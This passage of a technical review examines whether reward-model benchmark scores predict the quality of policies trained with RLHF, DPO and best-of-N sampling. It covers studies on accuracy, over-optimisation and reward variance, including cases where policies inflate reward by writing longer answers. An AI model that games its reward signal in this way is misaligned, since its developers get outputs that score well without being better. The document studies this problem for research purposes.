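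This is sensible advice, but the evidence comes from a single starting policy. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with the mismatched reward models using a weaker drift penalty, and the gap remained. They did not train a Llama policy with the same reward models, which would show whether the shared base model matters or the Llama-based reward models are just poor at training policies. If the base model matters, the Llama-based ones should do well there and the Tulu-based ones badly. A mismatch might hurt because reward models slightly favour text from their own model family, so a Llama-based one could reward changes in style that don't help Tulu on the tests, but nobody has shown that this effect is large enough to explain the gap.

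### Policies judged by people

Frick and colleagues tested whether the metrics in PPE predict how much people like the trained policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH. Nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores then ranked the answers. For each prompt, the researchers paired each model's top-ranked answer, as the chosen response, with a randomly selected answer from its ranking, as the rejected one. They then used DPO to train Llama separately on each of the nine resulting datasets.

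The nine policies ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three untrained Llama models for comparison, and the twelve models received 12,190 votes in total. A Bradley-Terry model converts these votes into the Arena score. The table also shows two of PPE's metrics: accuracy on individual human votes, and the rank correlation (times 100) between the reward model's ranking of 20 language models and the ranking by human votes.

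| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Rank correlation | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 93.2 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 90.5 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 76.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 69.0 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 89.2 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 88.1 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 95.5 | 1173 |
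| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 76.4 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 86.0 | 1172 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 1178 without this training, so four of the nine reward models did not improve it. The differences are modest. The gap between first and last is 44 points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of votes, and each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is the least accurate of the nine on individual votes but the best at ranking language models. This is possible because a ranking averages over many comparisons. Suppose that people prefer language model A's answer to B's 60% of the time, and that a reward model picks A's answer 55% of the time, regardless of which answer people prefer. It agrees with people on only $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 51\%$ of pairs, but with enough pairs it will correctly rank A above B. InternLM2-7B-Reward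 is right more often on single pairs but worse at ranking, so its mistakes must favour certain language models.

Accuracy predicted the Arena score better (correlation 0.71 in the table) than the ability to rank language models did (about −0.05). This makes sense because all the answers in training came from one language model, so being able to rank language models did not help.

Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena score better than PPE's correctness metrics did, and that maths was the most useful of the five correctness tests. When they adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with the human preference metrics fell slightly but those with the correctness metrics didn't. Human votes may therefore be the better predictor partly because style influences both the votes and the Arena scores. The length-based NaiveVerbosityModel baseline has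 59.8% accuracy on the votes, which is higher than the accuracy of three of the nine reward models.

The researchers also ranked reward models by their weaker categories instead of their average over categories, which raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak, so one bad category does more damage than the average indicates.

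These correlations are less certain than they look. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 for PPE, but with nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Removing the two Athene models lowers the correlation for accuracy from 0.71 to 0.28. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and category. If these were independent and none was truly related to the Arena score, about two would still have a correlation above 0.67 by chance.

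The paper reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the Arena results for nine reward models, which were picked partly for their high RewardBench scores. The correlation therefore means that RewardBench did not separate good reward models from one another, not that a low score is a good sign. The experiment also used DPO on a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy keeps producing new answers in response to the rewards.

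### Accuracy and over-optimisation

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a simulation, where the true reward is known, to study the link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy trained with it. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations.

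To measure success, they compared a policy $\pi$ optimised with the imperfect reward model with a policy $\pi^*$ optimised directly with the true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward of a policy's answers and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If $J$ starts at 1 and training with the true standard raises it to 3, then an imperfect reward model that raises it to 2 gets a result of 0.5, and one that lowers it to 0.6 gets −0.2.

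Accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and stress that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. This is because of over-optimisation, in which the policy's reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls.

Their theoretical argument starts with the simplest case, where the reward $r$ is the true reward $r^*$ plus independent noise $z$. If $r^*$ and $z$ are normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$, the expected share of a gain in reward that is real is

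$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Wen and colleagues work out the relationship between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but their integral also has an exact solution:

$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(\mathrm{acc} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

where $\pi$ is now the number 3.14 and not a policy. At 60% accuracy, only about 10% of the gain is real. At 75% it is half, and at 90% about 90%. So if a reward model with 75% accuracy scores an answer two points above average, the answer is on average one point better than average.

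In this simple case, a developer would need to know only a reward model's accuracy, and choosing answers with higher rewards would never make them worse on average. But real reward models make systematic mistakes, such as overrating long answers. A policy can learn to produce the overrated answers, and accuracy doesn't measure how easily it can do so. In the simulation, the true reward hardly fell under strong best-of-N selection when one model was the standard, but it fell for nearly all the reward models when another was, even though their accuracies were similar.

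Best-of-N sampling can exploit a reward model's mistakes only to a limited extent, because the answer must be among the N that the language model wrote. Measured by the same divergence as in the RLHF objective, the drift from the original model is at most about $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.8 for 16 answers. Even within this limit, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models chose worse programs on MBPP-Plus when they had more answers to choose from. PPO has no such limit unless developers add one. Wen and colleagues set the drift penalty to zero, so their PPO results show a harsher case than ordinary training.

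Accuracy would probably predict a trained language model's quality less well among published reward models than it did in this experiment. The reward models in the experiment differed mainly in how many random label errors they had learned from, whereas published ones also differ in base model, data and biases.

Wen and colleagues also looked for better ways to measure accuracy. Taking the test answers from the policy's own model did not reliably improve the predictions. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs had a chosen response near the top of the true ranking and a rejected one near the middle, probably because a policy in training soon produces mostly good answers. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, but it brought no significant benefit in PPO when the number of human comparisons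 was kept the same.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make a different objection: a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy very slowly. This happens if it gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. They measure the differences by the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

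which is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two answers drawn from the policy.

A small example shows why the variance matters. Suppose that a policy gives three answers about runny egg yolks with equal probability, and that the true order is six minutes, seven minutes, twelve minutes:

| | Six minutes | Seven minutes | Twelve minutes | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
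| Model A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 2 of 3 | 0.19 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable score, which determines its probability. A training step changes the score of answer $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y|x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. For the six-minute answer, this is $0.01/3$ with Model A and $0.6/3$ with Model B. The less accurate model therefore pushes the policy towards the best answer 60 times as hard.

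Razin and colleagues prove that for language models in general, the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this bound is ten times higher. Assuming the simplest kind of policy, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than an almost completely inaccurate one. The proof shows that such reward models exist but doesn't show that they are common.

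Multiplying all of Model A's rewards by 60 would enlarge the differences between them. Developers often rescale rewards, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling over a broad set of answers doesn't help if a reward model distinguishes well between those answers and poorly between the ones this policy writes. Rescaling within each small group of answers would help, but as described earlier, it can also amplify meaningless differences.

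In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's rewards without changing the order:

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
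|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In the first few passes, some imperfect reward models trained the policy faster than ArmoRM, which supplied the true reward but had a variance of only 0.256.

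The artificial sixth model has a large effect on these figures. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so the experiment can't show which of the two made them good or bad for training. Their order by accuracy on UltraFeedback is nearly the reverse, and that is the kind of accuracy a benchmark with a fixed set of answers measures. It may therefore be better to test reward models on answers from the policy, although Wen and colleagues found this less useful in their own simulation.

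Accuracy still matters for two reasons. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response, however small the gaps between its scores. And in longer training, the true reward can level off or fall when the reward model is inaccurate, so the early advantage of high variance may not last. Razin and colleagues ran a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score of the four (65.4) but the highest variance for every policy. Its own reward rose the most in training, without a matching rise in the true reward.

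Which of the four was best varied from policy to policy. Like Malik and colleagues' results, this suggests that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Low reward variance might explain why Llama-based reward models failed to improve Tulu, but Malik and colleagues don't report the variance. Combining several reward models could also help, since the combined rewards are less likely to all be nearly equal.

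### Newer studies

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes in RLHF. A higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model, which also led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, but made almost no difference to code. Larger reward models did better overall. According to the paper, how well a reward model resists exploitation matters more than its benchmark score.

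Generative reward models can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that also depends on whether the written reasoning is sound. On the HelpSteer3 preference data, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.37, and the stricter score at 0.95. But the accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that sampling error alone could hide a real relationship between accuracy and policy quality. The stricter score is promising, but it can't be used for scalar models, which give no reasons.

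*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual preferences, and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. It criticises earlier studies for using indirect measures of success, such as general question-answering tests. A benchmark of personal preferences should predict personalised results better than a general one, so the higher correlation doesn't make it the best guide for a developer training a policy to be good at maths.

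### Fitting the weights to a use

If some domains predict a particular use better than others, developers could choose the weights in the average accordingly. Let $a_{md}$ be reward model $m$'s accuracy in domain $d$, and $u_m$ the result of using that model, for example the policy's score after training. Ordinary regression would find the weights $w_d$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{m}\Big(u_m - b - \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{md}\Big)^2$$

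Weighting the domains differently is realistic for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues have results for 113 reward models and only six domains, and the domains seem to provide specific information. In Wen and colleagues' simulation, accuracy on maths pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths prompts, while no other category exceeded 0.35. With PPO, the correlation for maths was only 0.15, the lowest of any category, so a developer who gave maths a high weight for PPO might gain nothing.

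The number of models is the main obstacle in reinforcement learning. If $D$ domain scores have no real connection with the outcome, a regression on $M$ models will still appear to explain an average share of $D/(M-1)$ of the variance:

| Reward models | Variance "explained" by six useless domains | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 9, as in Frick and colleagues' experiment | 75% | 0.87 |
| 17, as in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs | 38% | 0.61 |
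| 113, as in their best-of-N study | 5% | 0.23 |

With nine reward models, fitting the weights would produce a correlation of about 0.87 from pure noise, the same as the correlation observed in the best-of-N study.

Testing the weights on reward models left out of the fit would reveal this. The test should leave out whole families of models that share a base model or training data, because related models tend to have similar scores and results. Developers can also keep the weights close to equal unless the data strongly favours a change, and rule out negative weights, which would raise a model's average for doing worse on a dataset.

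Even well-fitted weights apply only to the policy, prompts and outcome tests used to fit them. The Focus domain predicted little in the best-of-N study because none of the seven tests measured it, so a regression might give it almost no weight. A developer whose users often get answers to the wrong question would then choose a reward model while giving little weight to the domain that matters most to them. When answers can be checked automatically, a developer using best-of-N sampling can more simply generate several answers to each prompt from the intended use once, have every candidate reward model choose among them, and compare the results.
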